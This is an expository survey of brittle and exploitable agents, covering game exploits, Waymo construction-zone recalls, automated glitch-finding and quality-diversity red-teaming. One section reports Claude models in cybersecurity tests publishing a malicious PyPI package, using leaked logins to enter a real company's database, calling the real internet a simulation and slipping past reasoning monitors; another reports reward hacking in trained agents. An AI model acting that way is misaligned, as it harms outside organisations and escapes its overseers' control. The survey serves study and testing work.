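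The tests mostly leave out an opponent who notices the weakness and changes strategy to exploit it. In the altered Pong, the opponent stands still only because edits to the game's memory hold it in place. A person who noticed that this confused the agent would stand still on purpose, and might then find the shots the agent was least able to return.

An experiment that changed a program's available actions instead of its observations suggests how much more damage chosen changes could do than random ones. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained an attacker to remove legal moves from a poker program at chosen moments. In Leduc poker, the program lost 2.57 units a hand when the attacker chose which moves to remove, and 1.17 when the choice was random. In a larger version of the game, the losses were 3.00 and 0.63. Kujur also found that the attack did more damage when both sides kept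 learning during it than when the opponent had stopped learning.

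## Incident records: robotaxis, military sensors and AI agents in real settings

Outside games and laboratories, most evidence of brittle agents comes from incident records, such as news reports, filings to regulators and companies' investigations of their own systems. In some incidents, people deliberately tricked the agent, much as players exploit a game's AI, while in others the agent failed without anyone trying to fool it.

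### A cone on the bonnet

In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing how to disable a robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, by checking that it is empty and gently putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The trick stopped cars run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, a spin-off of General Motors, according to *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023). The group complained that robotaxis block buses and emergency vehicles, and timed its protest for the week before a state hearing on letting the cars run round the clock.

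This is very close to a game exploit. Anyone could do it, and it worked because the car probably did what its designers wanted. Taylor doesn't explain why the cars stopped, but they were probably using a fallback. A driverless car needs one for situations its software can't interpret, and on a city street the obvious choice is to stop and wait for help. Something on the bonnet could be blocking a sensor, or it could be a person.

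An empty car might have to stop even if its software recognised the cone perfectly, because there is no driver to get out and remove it. So the trick doesn't necessarily reveal poor perception or judgement, whereas putting a bucket on a Skyrim shopkeeper's head clearly exposes the game AI's poor judgement.

Cruise told Taylor that the protest had little effect on its fleet. Nobody seems to have counted how many cars stopped or how many drove off with the cone. It is unclear whether the trick still works in 2026. Waymo has changed its software since then, but making a car less likely to stop would also make it more likely to drive away with a person on the bonnet.

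### Into closed lanes

On freeways in 2026, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem and kept driving where they should have stopped or stayed out. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo owns all the cars, so the recall was a software update. The filing describes 13 times cars entered these zones and mentions "other events" without details, so the true number may be higher.

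The autumn figures in the table come from Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | 6 in Phoenix, past signs closing a ramp | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the cars' response to closures |
| 18 May | 7 in the San Francisco Bay Area, between the cones closing a lane | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
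| 16–29 June | | Waymo updates every affected car, and starts to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | 8 | |
| 9 November | 3 | California bars driverless Waymos from its freeways on 11 November |

Waymo said the spring entries may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. Better recognition would fix only the first fault, in which the car misinterprets the cones and signs. In the second, the car may interpret them correctly and still drive between the cones because its policy ranks some other danger higher.

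Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and all seven Bay Area incidents happened on another. Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. A construction site that confuses one Waymo will probably confuse others that run the same software, though it may not confuse every human driver. Game exploits are also repeatable because the AI runs the same software each time.

The June update was supposed to improve recognition, give construction zones a higher priority and slow a car that detects it may be in one. After the autumn entries, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard". Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closure on 5 November and that another tried the next day to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back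 traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that footage shows an officer swerving in front of that car to slow it down.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide and issued a new recall covering all 4,488 of its cars. In late November it was still working on a remedy, and as an interim measure it is keeping the cars off freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return to freeways in California.

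### 82% fewer injury crashes

Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, an 82% reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The figure covers 271 million driverless miles, and the difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million miles also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

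The construction-zone entries don't contradict these figures. If the 841 avoided crashes are 82% of the human total, people would have had about 841 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1,026 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars had about 185. Even if all 13 spring entries had ended in an injury crash, Waymo's total would be about 198, and the reduction would still be about 81%.

Like OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate, then, Waymo's average says little about rare situations. The average is still the better guide for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver in the city. For a road worker standing behind a row of cones, the behaviour at the cones matters much more. (Human drivers stray into closed lanes too, and a fair comparison would need to know how often.)

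### Stopping and carrying on

The cone protest and the freeway recall suggest a trade-off. Pranksters can easily block a car that stops whenever its input is odd. If the car carries on instead, it is harder to block but will eventually drive into something its designers did not foresee.

Other Waymo recalls show that a car can detect an unusual situation and still respond unsafely. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane it might not get through. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for school buses with flashing red lights but set off again before the lights went out.

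A second recall in November 2026 came after a collision at an intersection. A Waymo had been following a police officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). This resembles a video game guard losing interest when the player steps behind a wall, though it is unclear from the brief account whether the car lost track of the officer or misjudged what to do next.

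Stopping isn't always the cautious choice either. A car that stops in a city street can obstruct others, and San Francisco's fire chief, quoted by Taylor, said that robotaxis had blocked fire engines. On a freeway, a stopped car is a hazard to everyone behind it. This may partly explain why Waymo's software gave so much weight to other freeway hazards, but the filing doesn't include that explanation.

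Making the cars more cautious would also make them easier for pranksters to disrupt. If a car slows down whenever it detects a possible construction zone, somebody could slow it down with a few cones. Online games had the same problem when developers made unreachable monsters invulnerable and players began using the rule to escape. California avoided the trade-off by removing the cars from the roads where they had failed, which works immediately but leaves their driving policy unchanged.

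### The Marines and the cardboard box

A popular story about brittle AI, in which US Marines sneak up on a robot meant to detect them, comes from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book about AI and military power by former Pentagon policy analyst Paul Scharre. According to Business Insider, a team from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training the robot's detection system with a group of Marines. Eight of the Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it before it detected them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked up behind branches from a fir tree.

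The story is not well attested. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* traces it to a page of the book, which Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, posted on Twitter. Someone called Phil tells the story on that page, and the many later articles repeat his account without adding independent evidence. Some also change details. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) attributes the test to the US Army, and WashU's version (2023) changes six days to a week and 300 metres to 300 yards.

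Phil's account is plausible, and Scharre is a serious analyst, but the account lacks the details needed to use it as a test. The retellings describe what five of the eight Marines did, but not how many approaches failed or whether the system reliably detected people who simply walked up to it that day. If it had missed those people too, the box would have made no difference.

If the story is accurate, it is a clear case of distribution shift. According to HotHardware, the algorithm was trained to detect people walking, and a somersaulting Marine looks quite different. The box was in plain view, and a human sentry would have wondered why it was moving. Players of the Metal Gear Solid games also hide from guards under cardboard boxes, but the games' designers provided the box for that purpose.

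### Models that called the internet a simulation

An agent can also receive all the information it needs and still act as if it were in a different environment. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked a model to break into a mock target and retrieve a secret piece of text. The testers told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

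The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model read that a user of the mock target would regularly install a certain Python package. Nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public site that distributes most Python software. The model spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account, then published malicious code under that name. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them, which belonged to a security company, leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into the company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

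The model kept describing all this as a simulation. To test whether the evidence had been unclear, Anthropic showed each result from the session in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly labelled only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

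The problem was the model's belief about its situation, not its input. The model was right that the mock target was a simulation, but it kept applying that belief after it had reached the internet. This resembles the Super Mario Bros. glitch in which Mario keeps climbing after the vine is gone.

But correcting the belief did not fix Mythos 5's behavior, whereas clearing the stored value would fix Mario's. Anthropic's researchers replayed the session from just before the model committed to the upload, and added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them, as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to upload the software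 in 22% of replays.

The researchers also tried reminding the model to interact only with systems named in its task. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model continues largely because it has already started.

Two of the other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, because the exercise's fictional target had the same name. An internal research model ran tests, wrongly concluded it was using a replica of the entire internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake. When the researchers replayed that session, the model usually carried on.

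Nobody was trying to exploit these models, and the tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. But someone could try to exploit an agent by telling it that a real target is a simulation. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The improvement is hard to interpret because the recreation was a simulation, and the newer models correctly described it as one before they did any harm.

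### How failures reach the record

Each of these records depends on somebody noticing a failure and reporting it. Taylor reports that San Francisco's fire department had logged 66 incidents with robotaxis since May 2022. The transport agency had 12 reports from about seven months, and the true figure could be much higher. Like the Skyrim videos, these records rarely include cases where the system didn't fail, such as a cone that didn't stop a car or a lane closure that a car handled correctly.

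Incident counts can also rise because more people are looking for incidents. Claims Journal reports that most of Waymo's school-bus violations came after the company said it had fixed the problem. This is good evidence that the fix was incomplete, but it doesn't show that the cars got worse, since the fleet may have driven more and drawn more attention.

The operator usually explains the cause, because it has the data. Waymo left the cause field empty in both versions of its construction-zone filing, the one NHTSA received on 17 June and the July update, although it gave its two possible reasons elsewhere in the form. The operator's interests can also affect how it describes events. According to Potter, Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the California regulator considered them recurrent.

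Databases that collect such reports can lose more detail. A summary marked as AI-generated in the OECD's *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026) attributes the recall to cars failing to recognise and avoid closed construction zones. It omits the possibility that the software gave other hazards too high a priority. A researcher who sorted incidents by such summaries could easily classify this one as purely a perception failure.

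An operator's account of an incident can change, as Anthropic's did. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), the company disclosed three incidents, which it thought were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its first search, of about 141,000 session records, had also missed a set of sessions with internet access, which included a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million records found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

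Anthropic also tested whether its newer automatic monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them, like the model, to classify the internet as a simulation.

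## How exploits in games are discovered, by people and by programs

People discover incidents like Waymo's by chance. In games, many players look for failures deliberately, a practice they call glitch hunting. Researchers and game studios have also written programs that search for them.

### From an oddity to a trick

A glitch hunt often starts with an accident. In 2007 a player of The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker discovered how to make the hero, Link, hover and mentioned it on a forum, but nobody took notice, according to ZeldaSpeedRuns' *History*, a log kept by the game's speedrunners. Another player found the same glitch in June 2010 by jumping out of a boat into lava and mashing a button. A third player, KlydeStorm, reproduced it using the knock Link takes when he is hurt. Within five days, players had used the hover to skip two keys and two bosses.

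In most glitch hunts, a player notices something odd and makes it happen again. Players then work out the cause, look for a use and publish a method that others can follow. Any of these steps can fail. Forward and colleagues mention a Super Mario 64 player who finished a level because, people believe, a cosmic ray changed one bit of the console's memory. If so, no sequence of button presses will reproduce the glitch.

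Finding a use for a glitch can be as hard as finding the glitch. Cook and colleagues note that a glitch's usefulness isn't always obvious, and that some glitches seem too hard for a person to perform. Glitch hunters also try tricks that worked in other games, since games often share code. For example, Wind Waker players took brakesliding, a fast way of moving, from Skyward Sword, a later Zelda game.

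### The Barrier Skip

Early in The Wind Waker, Link visits the sunken kingdom of Hyrule to collect a sword. A bridge there leads to the game's final area, but a magical barrier blocks it until much later in the story. Kotaku's *Wind Waker Speedrunner Finds Glitch People Thought Was Impossible* explains that the barrier is extremely high, and that the game pushes Link back out if he enters the space behind it.

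In June 2010 a player got behind the first of the barrier's invisible walls, and in 2012 another tested a theory for getting past the whole barrier. Players eventually offered a bounty of at least $800 for a working method. In August 2016 a player called Girtana1 posted a video of Link on the far side, but it didn't show how he got there. Players had seen so many fakes that they didn't believe it, and Girtana1 took it down. LinkOscuro then got through in the high-definition remake, using a recently discovered glitch that makes Link move extremely fast.

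That success took some luck, and nobody could repeat it reliably. A few months later, Girtana1 got through again while running software that recorded every controller input. According to Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning*, players used the recording to work out a fairly consistent method, in which Link lines up with a nearby wall and slides into the barrier at high speed.

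The speed glitch doesn't exist in the original GameCube version, so players of that version had to make the barrier disappear. On 27 June 2019, a player found a way to get an arrow stuck in Link's hand. Five days later, another player used this to produce endless arrows, and three days after that, dragonbane0 performed the Barrier Skip. According to Kotaku Australia, the player fires arrows inside Hyrule Castle until the game has to remove other objects to free memory. The arrows remain when Link goes outside, so the game has no room for the barrier. This is an entity-limit fault, like the one that makes enemy plants invisible in Mario games.

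In May 2016, Dragonbane0 proposed a skip based on unloading objects, so players seem to have had a use in mind for three years before anyone found a practical glitch for it.

The fastest GameCube time fell from 3 hours 29 minutes on 12 July 2019 to 1 hour 15 minutes on 28 July. Players were also finding better routes and quicker ways to fill the memory, so the Barrier Skip doesn't account for the whole improvement. By December 2024 the record was 44 minutes 19 seconds.

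According to Kotaku's reports, players reproduced the Barrier Skip in the HD version only months after the first accidental success, not years after, as Forward and colleagues write. The GameCube version did take about three more years, but players used a different method there.

### How players make a tool-assisted speedrun

Recording inputs was decisive for the HD Barrier Skip and is also the basis of tool-assisted speedruns. Players make these on an emulator, a program that imitates a console. TASVideos, a community site for such runs, describes the basic tools. Frame advance runs the game for one frame and then pauses it, so the player has unlimited time to choose the next input. A savestate is a complete copy of the game's memory that the player can reload at any time. An input file lists the buttons pressed on every frame since the game was switched on, and replaying it reproduces the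 whole run.

TASVideos suggests that beginners practice by finding the first frame on which pressing a button will get past the title screen. The player saves before that point, tries a frame, reloads and tries an earlier or later one. If 200 frames are possible and the player halves the range each time, this takes at most eight tries. Much of the work on a full run is repeating short segments like this until the result can't be improved.

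Savestates greatly reduce the number of attempts needed in a search that involves guessing. Suppose a trick needs ten correct moves in a row and each move has four options. A player who guesses at random and restarts after every mistake needs about 4¹⁰, or roughly a million, attempts on average. With a savestate after each correct move, the player needs about four guesses per move, or 40 in total. This only works if the player can tell that a move was correct before completing the trick.

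More advanced tools help players find the cause of a glitch. TASVideos' *Memory observing* explains how to find where a game stores a character's position or speed in memory and watch the value change. Players can then see exact values, including fractions too small to see on the screen. They can also translate the game's machine code into readable instructions and pause the game whenever a particular instruction runs.

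Some players write scripts that try many inputs automatically. In spring 2024, Wind Waker players used an improved script by TrogWW to find many new places where a bomb can push Link through a wall. But people still make most of the decisions. Cook and colleagues stress that people compose tool-assisted runs by hand, without an AI search to guide them. Ordinary speedrunners also take ideas from these runs, and have learned to perform some Super Mario Bros. tricks that once seemed possible only with tools.

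### Random inputs and the spike jump

Forward and colleagues observe that glitch hunters mostly rely on reverse engineering and seldom use the automatic methods that software engineers use to find bugs. Cook and colleagues tried a very simple automatic search on games for PICO-8, a modern game engine with the limits of an old console.

Researchers wanted a program to discover the spike jump, a technique from the PICO-8 game Celeste. The game's spikes kill the player's character only if she is moving towards them. She can therefore jump up through spikes from below, touch the floor to restore her ability to dash through the air, and jump off again.

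The program generated random input files, with inputs only on every fifth frame. It played each file from the same starting point and scored the result with a formula. After a short series of runs, it rediscovered the spike jump.

The program had a lot of help, because the team started every run in a test level for the spike jump. Cook and colleagues also note that rediscovering a known glitch is different from finding a new one. To find another way across the spikes, the program would have to avoid the spike jump. That is hard to enforce, because a player can perform the same trick with different timings or irrelevant button presses. They suggest changing the goal instead, for example by accepting only runs faster than the spike jump or using levels that nobody knows how to beat.

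The team also built a program that can step a PICO-8 game forwards and backwards one frame at a time and search for unfamiliar situations. They ran it on three unmodified games but report no new glitches.

### Walk Monster and exploring trees

A tester also needs a rule, called a test oracle, for deciding whether something has gone wrong. For a search of a game's map, the rule can be simple. The player should be able to reach every place the designers intended, and shouldn't fall through the floor or get stuck in a wall.

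The programmer Casey Muratori wrote about a tester of this kind, Walk Monster, in 2012, during development of the puzzle game The Witness. *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes it as an automatic tool for testing which places a player can reach. Another developer learned from Muratori's blog about a suitable search method, the rapidly exploring random tree, and built a tester with it. Handmade Network's *Rapidly Exploring Random Trees* describes how that version works:

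1. The program picks a random point on the map.
2. It finds the closest position that it has already reached.
3. From there, it moves towards the random point using the same movement code as the player.
4. It stores the new position, the input it used and whether the movement worked properly.

Choosing a random point first makes the search spread outwards. Suppose a corridor is 100 metres long and the program has reached every metre mark from 0 to 10. About 90% of random points are beyond the 10-metre mark, and that mark is the closest reached position to all of them, so the program continues from the edge of the explored area about 90% of the time. If it picked one of its 11 positions at random instead, it would continue from the edge only 9% of the time.

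After about 10,000 steps, the developer had roughly 200 inputs that triggered a bug in the game's collision code. One patch of ground stayed empty because the search had fallen through the floor and was exploring underneath. The developer fixed this by no longer letting the search continue from faulty positions. With the stored inputs, the developer could easily repeat each bug and step through the code.

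Muratori went beyond fixing individual bugs, and says in *Killing the Walk Monster* (2018) that The Witness shipped with a new movement system that was "provably robust".

The same search can also explore spaces that aren't physical. In *Taking the Scenic Route* (2018), each point is a list of numbers that represents a moment in a console game. The program picks a random list, loads a snapshot of the most similar moment it has reached and tries to get closer to the random list. The paper compares this method with a simpler "chaos monkey", which presses random buttons about as often as human players press them.

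### Fuzzing a Mario game

Engineers who look for security flaws often use fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. Many fuzzers keep an input if it makes the program run code that no earlier input reached, and then alter that input further. Fuzzers usually detect a bug by checking whether the program crashes.

Neither rule suits a game like Super Mario Bros. very well. Much the same code runs whether Mario is at the start of a level or near its end, so a fuzzer that only tracks code can't detect his progress. In 2020 researchers got around this with IJON, a fuzzer that lets a person mark which stored values matter. They marked Mario's position, so the fuzzer kept inputs that took him further.

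Forward and colleagues note that many of the glitches speedrunners exploit don't crash the game, which may be why software engineers have paid them little attention. A fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss a glitch that lets Mario walk through a wall.

### Go-Explore and curiosity

Go-Explore, a search method from 2019, combines random actions with saved states. Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022) used it to test game maps for Microsoft in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*. Their program saves a position whenever it is more than a metre from every position already saved. After every 128 steps, it returns to a saved position and takes random actions from there. In one version, the chance of choosing a position is inversely proportional to the number of earlier visits, so the program is 100 times as likely to choose a position visited once as one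 visited 100 times.

The test compares where the program goes with the navigation mesh that the game's characters use. If the program gets more than three metres from the mesh, it has probably reached a place the designers didn't expect. If it never reaches some part of the mesh, something may be blocking the way. A place the player can reach and the characters can't might also be a safespot, though a person would have to check.

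On a small map with two planted bugs, the search consistently found both. One let the player climb the outer wall and fall off the map, and the other let the player enter a solid block. The search also covered a 1.5 by 1.5 kilometre city within 10 hours on one machine, using 16 agents at once, and found places where the player could escape the map.

Lu and colleagues also tried having the program return to positions near parts of the mesh it hadn't reached. This covered the city's mesh fastest but found far fewer different positions overall. A search that heads for the places designers expect players to go will tend to miss unexpected places, where many exploits are.

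Game studios have also tested maps with curiosity-driven agents, which earn a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. One common version uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to predict the first one's output for every situation the agent meets. Its predictions are usually worse in new situations, so the prediction error serves as the reward.

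*Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* argues that random actions wouldn't be enough in complex games. Lu and colleagues found the opposite on their large map. When they let a curious agent return to saved positions, as Go-Explore does, it was ahead at first but ended up behind random actions. They suspect that what it learned in one part of the map didn't help in later parts. A curious agent's network can also forget places it has already explored, a problem that a list of saved positions doesn't have. This comparison covers one type of curiosity on a few maps, but it suggests that choosing good places to restart from can matter more than clever exploration.

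### Searching for easy goals

The methods above look for new places or situations, but a search can also look for behaviour that wins too easily. In 2004 Chan, Denzinger and colleagues used an evolutionary search to look for easy goals in the FIFA football games. An evolutionary search tries many candidates, keeps the best, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats. In 2005 Southey and colleagues used machine learning to look for situations where scoring was too easy.

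Electronic Arts, which published those games, has recently searched for easy goals in its ice hockey game. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning to score against the scripted goalkeeper in a development version of EA SPORTS NHL 26. So that people could copy the agents, the team gave them the controls on an ordinary gamepad, let them act only every five frames and smoothed their stick movements.

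The team trained 20 agents separately, each from a different random start, but the agents found only two tricks. Nine learned one type of shot from the left of the goal, and 11 learned a backhand shot from the right. Each agent had converged on one of the best ways to score. Developers using agents like these as testers would have to fix one weakness before they could find the next.

The team trained the agents one after another and stopped rewarding tricks that earlier agents had found. After each agent finished training, it played until it had scored 100 goals, and the program stored the agent's average shooting position and most common type of shot. Later agents got no reward for a goal if they used the same type of shot from within two metres of that position. Thirty rounds took 48 hours on one PC.

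This is a practical answer to the problem Cook and colleagues raised about forbidding a known trick. It works because two numbers for position and a type of shot are enough to describe a hockey trick reasonably well. Developers can also start the list with tricks they already know. Defining what counts as "the same trick" would be much harder for a glitch like the spike jump.

Six of the tricks matched exploits that human testers had previously found in sessions lasting hours, though nobody had told the agents what to look for. These exploits were still in the game because the team had used an outdated version. Some agents also learned to score without shooting, which surprised the team. The program can measure how often a trick scores, but a person still has to decide whether it is an exploit or just good hockey.

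### Language models as testers

A testing program built on a language model can read menus and quest instructions, and may be able to explain why something looks wrong. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes TITAN, a testing program for online role-playing games. TITAN gives the model a simplified description of the game's state, limits the actions it can choose and uses separate checks to detect bugs. In two commercial games, it completed more tasks and found more bugs than human testers and earlier programs. Four of the bugs were previously unknown, which is better evidence of discovery than rediscovering the spike jump.

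By late 2026, developers could use general-purpose agents for this work with little modification. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) tested several models in 96 trials each on games with planted bugs. Planting the bugs lets researchers calculate what share a tester finds. The researchers also counted false reports, because a person has to check each one. They converted successful playthroughs into scripts that can complete the game again without the model, so repeating a test takes much less computation. They concluded that the agents were "useful and affordable for game playtesting".

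Speedrunning is a harder test of whether a model can improve on what people have found. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) gave models nine games. In one setting, a model writes a complete list of inputs, receives the run's progress and frame count, and edits the list, usually 200 times. This is similar to making a tool-assisted speedrun. The oracle is the number of frames, so a glitch that saves time counts as an improvement even if nobody recognises it as a glitch.

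No model matched a human world record. The closest runs, in the platform game SuperTux, took 118% of the record time. In a separate test, models played Pokémon from the screen, and the best run to the first badge took 160,021 frames, about four times the record. The test used models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and developers have released stronger ones since.

Having a successful run to start from turned out to be a disadvantage. On one level, the researchers gave seven models a run that took 9,498 frames, and none of them improved it by more than 12%. When six models had to start with nothing, five finished the level about four to five times faster than they had when improving the existing run. The models seem to have polished the slow route instead of looking for another. (The sixth model could finish only with the run it was given.)

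A model's training data may also include speedrunners' descriptions of a glitch, so a model that uses the glitch may not have discovered it. Fujinuma and colleagues therefore included open-source games that resemble famous ones but probably appear much less often in training data, such as SuperTux alongside Super Mario Bros.

### Exploits nobody asked for

Some agents have found exploits when their designers only wanted them to play the game. OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored 20% more than human players on average.

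In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as satisfying the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk exploited a simulator bug by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

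An agent can also exploit errors in a simulator that is a neural network. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a simulation that a network had learned from the game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. This didn't work in the real game, where the monsters followed the game's code. The researchers made the simulation more random, which made its errors harder to exploit.

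These agents were optimisers, programs that search for whatever scores highest and compare actions only by their scores, so they weren't trying to cheat. A human player of CoastRunners knows that a boat race has a finish line and may never think of staying in the lagoon, but the agent's reward didn't make finishing the race better than circling there.

Optimisers also make far more attempts than most players. If each random attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding an exploit, the chance of finding it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

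| Attempts | Chance of finding the exploit at least once |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

A person who triggers an exploit by accident may not notice it, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning tends to repeat whatever earned it a reward. Krakovna and colleagues add that a better learning method may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses. Designers therefore have to specify tasks more carefully as agents improve.

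An optimiser still finds only a narrow range of glitches. Once it has a trick that scores well, it gains little from searching for others, as the 20 hockey agents showed. It also won't learn to use a glitch that doesn't affect its score, even if a speedrunner might find it useful.

### What a search depends on

All of these methods work best when a program can replay a run exactly. If the same inputs sometimes have different effects, a tester can't be sure what caused a glitch. According to TASVideos, even in a game that replays exactly, changing one early input usually ruins the rest of a recorded run, because later events depend on earlier ones. Players of online games can't save the state of the company's server, so Navak had to measure World of Warcraft's leashes by walking away from monsters again and again.

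Resets need to be quick as well. Go-Explore depends on returning to any saved position, but Cook and colleagues found that a PICO-8 game can't fully save and restore its own state, so they had to use an outside tool.

The program also needs access to the right actions. Cook and colleagues give the example of Resident Evil 7, whose speedrunners repeatedly open the graphics menu during a run to change the frame rate limit. As far as Cook and colleagues know, no game-playing agent has ever been able to change a game's settings. In 2024 a Wind Waker player found that unplugging a connected Game Boy Advance twice lets the player use a certain item in the final dungeon, a trick that a program would never discover if it could only press buttons.

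A clear oracle is often the hardest requirement. A rule can easily check whether a player has left the map, but rules cover only the failures somebody has imagined. Skyrim's designers apparently hadn't thought of the bucket trick, so nobody would have written a test for it. A score can avoid this problem, because an agent rewarded for stealing without being detected could in principle find the trick without any rule about buckets. But the agent would earn nothing until it succeeded, so it might need an enormous number of attempts.

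## Trials of these search methods in red-teaming AI systems

Red-teaming an AI system means searching for inputs or situations that make it fail. The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice to the Prussian army of the early 19th century, and the word "red" to Cold War simulations in which the RAND Corporation used that colour for the Soviet Union.

Red-teamers have the same problem as EA's hockey testers, whose 20 agents found only two ways to score. Several newer methods therefore search for attacks that are varied as well as successful.

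### The best of every kind

A quality-diversity search keeps the best example found in each of many categories, instead of one overall best. MAP-Elites, a simple and common version, works like this:

1. A person chooses some features, and the program uses them to divide all possible examples into the cells of a grid, called the archive.
2. The program puts random examples in some of the cells and scores them.
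3. It picks an example from the archive and changes it slightly.
4. It scores the new example and finds the cell that matches its features.
5. If that cell is empty or holds an example with a lower score, the new one goes in. The program then returns to step 3.

Each example competes only with the one in its own cell, so a single excellent trick can't replace all the others. A mediocre example in one cell can also lead to a good one in another after a small change. Go-Explore benefits similarly from returning to saved positions.

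### Football positions that TiZero misplays

MADRID, a method in Mikayel Samvelyan's thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, uses this search to find situations where a trained agent plays badly. Samvelyan tested it on TiZero, an agent that controls a team's ten outfield players in a simulated football game. TiZero had trained for 45 days and clearly beat earlier programs.

MADRID searches for starting positions, each specifying the locations of the ball and the 20 outfield players. Its archive divides the pitch into 160 cells by the ball's location, with a separate set of cells for each of 51 comparison teams. These teams are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three scripted bots.

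The score estimates regret, which is how much better another team would do than TiZero from the same position. Scoring a goal counts as 1, conceding one as −1, and play stops after 128 steps (a full match has 3,000). The comparison team plays TiZero, then TiZero plays a copy of itself, and the program subtracts the second result from the first. The following positions are invented.

| Position | Comparison team against TiZero | TiZero against its copy | Regret |
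| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any team would score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any team would concede | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| TiZero wastes a good chance | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| TiZero scores an own goal | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Regret is therefore low in positions that are easy or hopeless for everyone. Regret also serves as a test oracle for the search, so no one has to list the ways an agent can play football badly.

In random positions, average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero is the stronger team. MADRID still found positions with high regret all over the pitch. In around 90% of the positions it found, a weaker team did better than TiZero. The comparison teams scored about 70% of the time. A version that kept the archive but created every new position from scratch did about as well at first but then fell behind.

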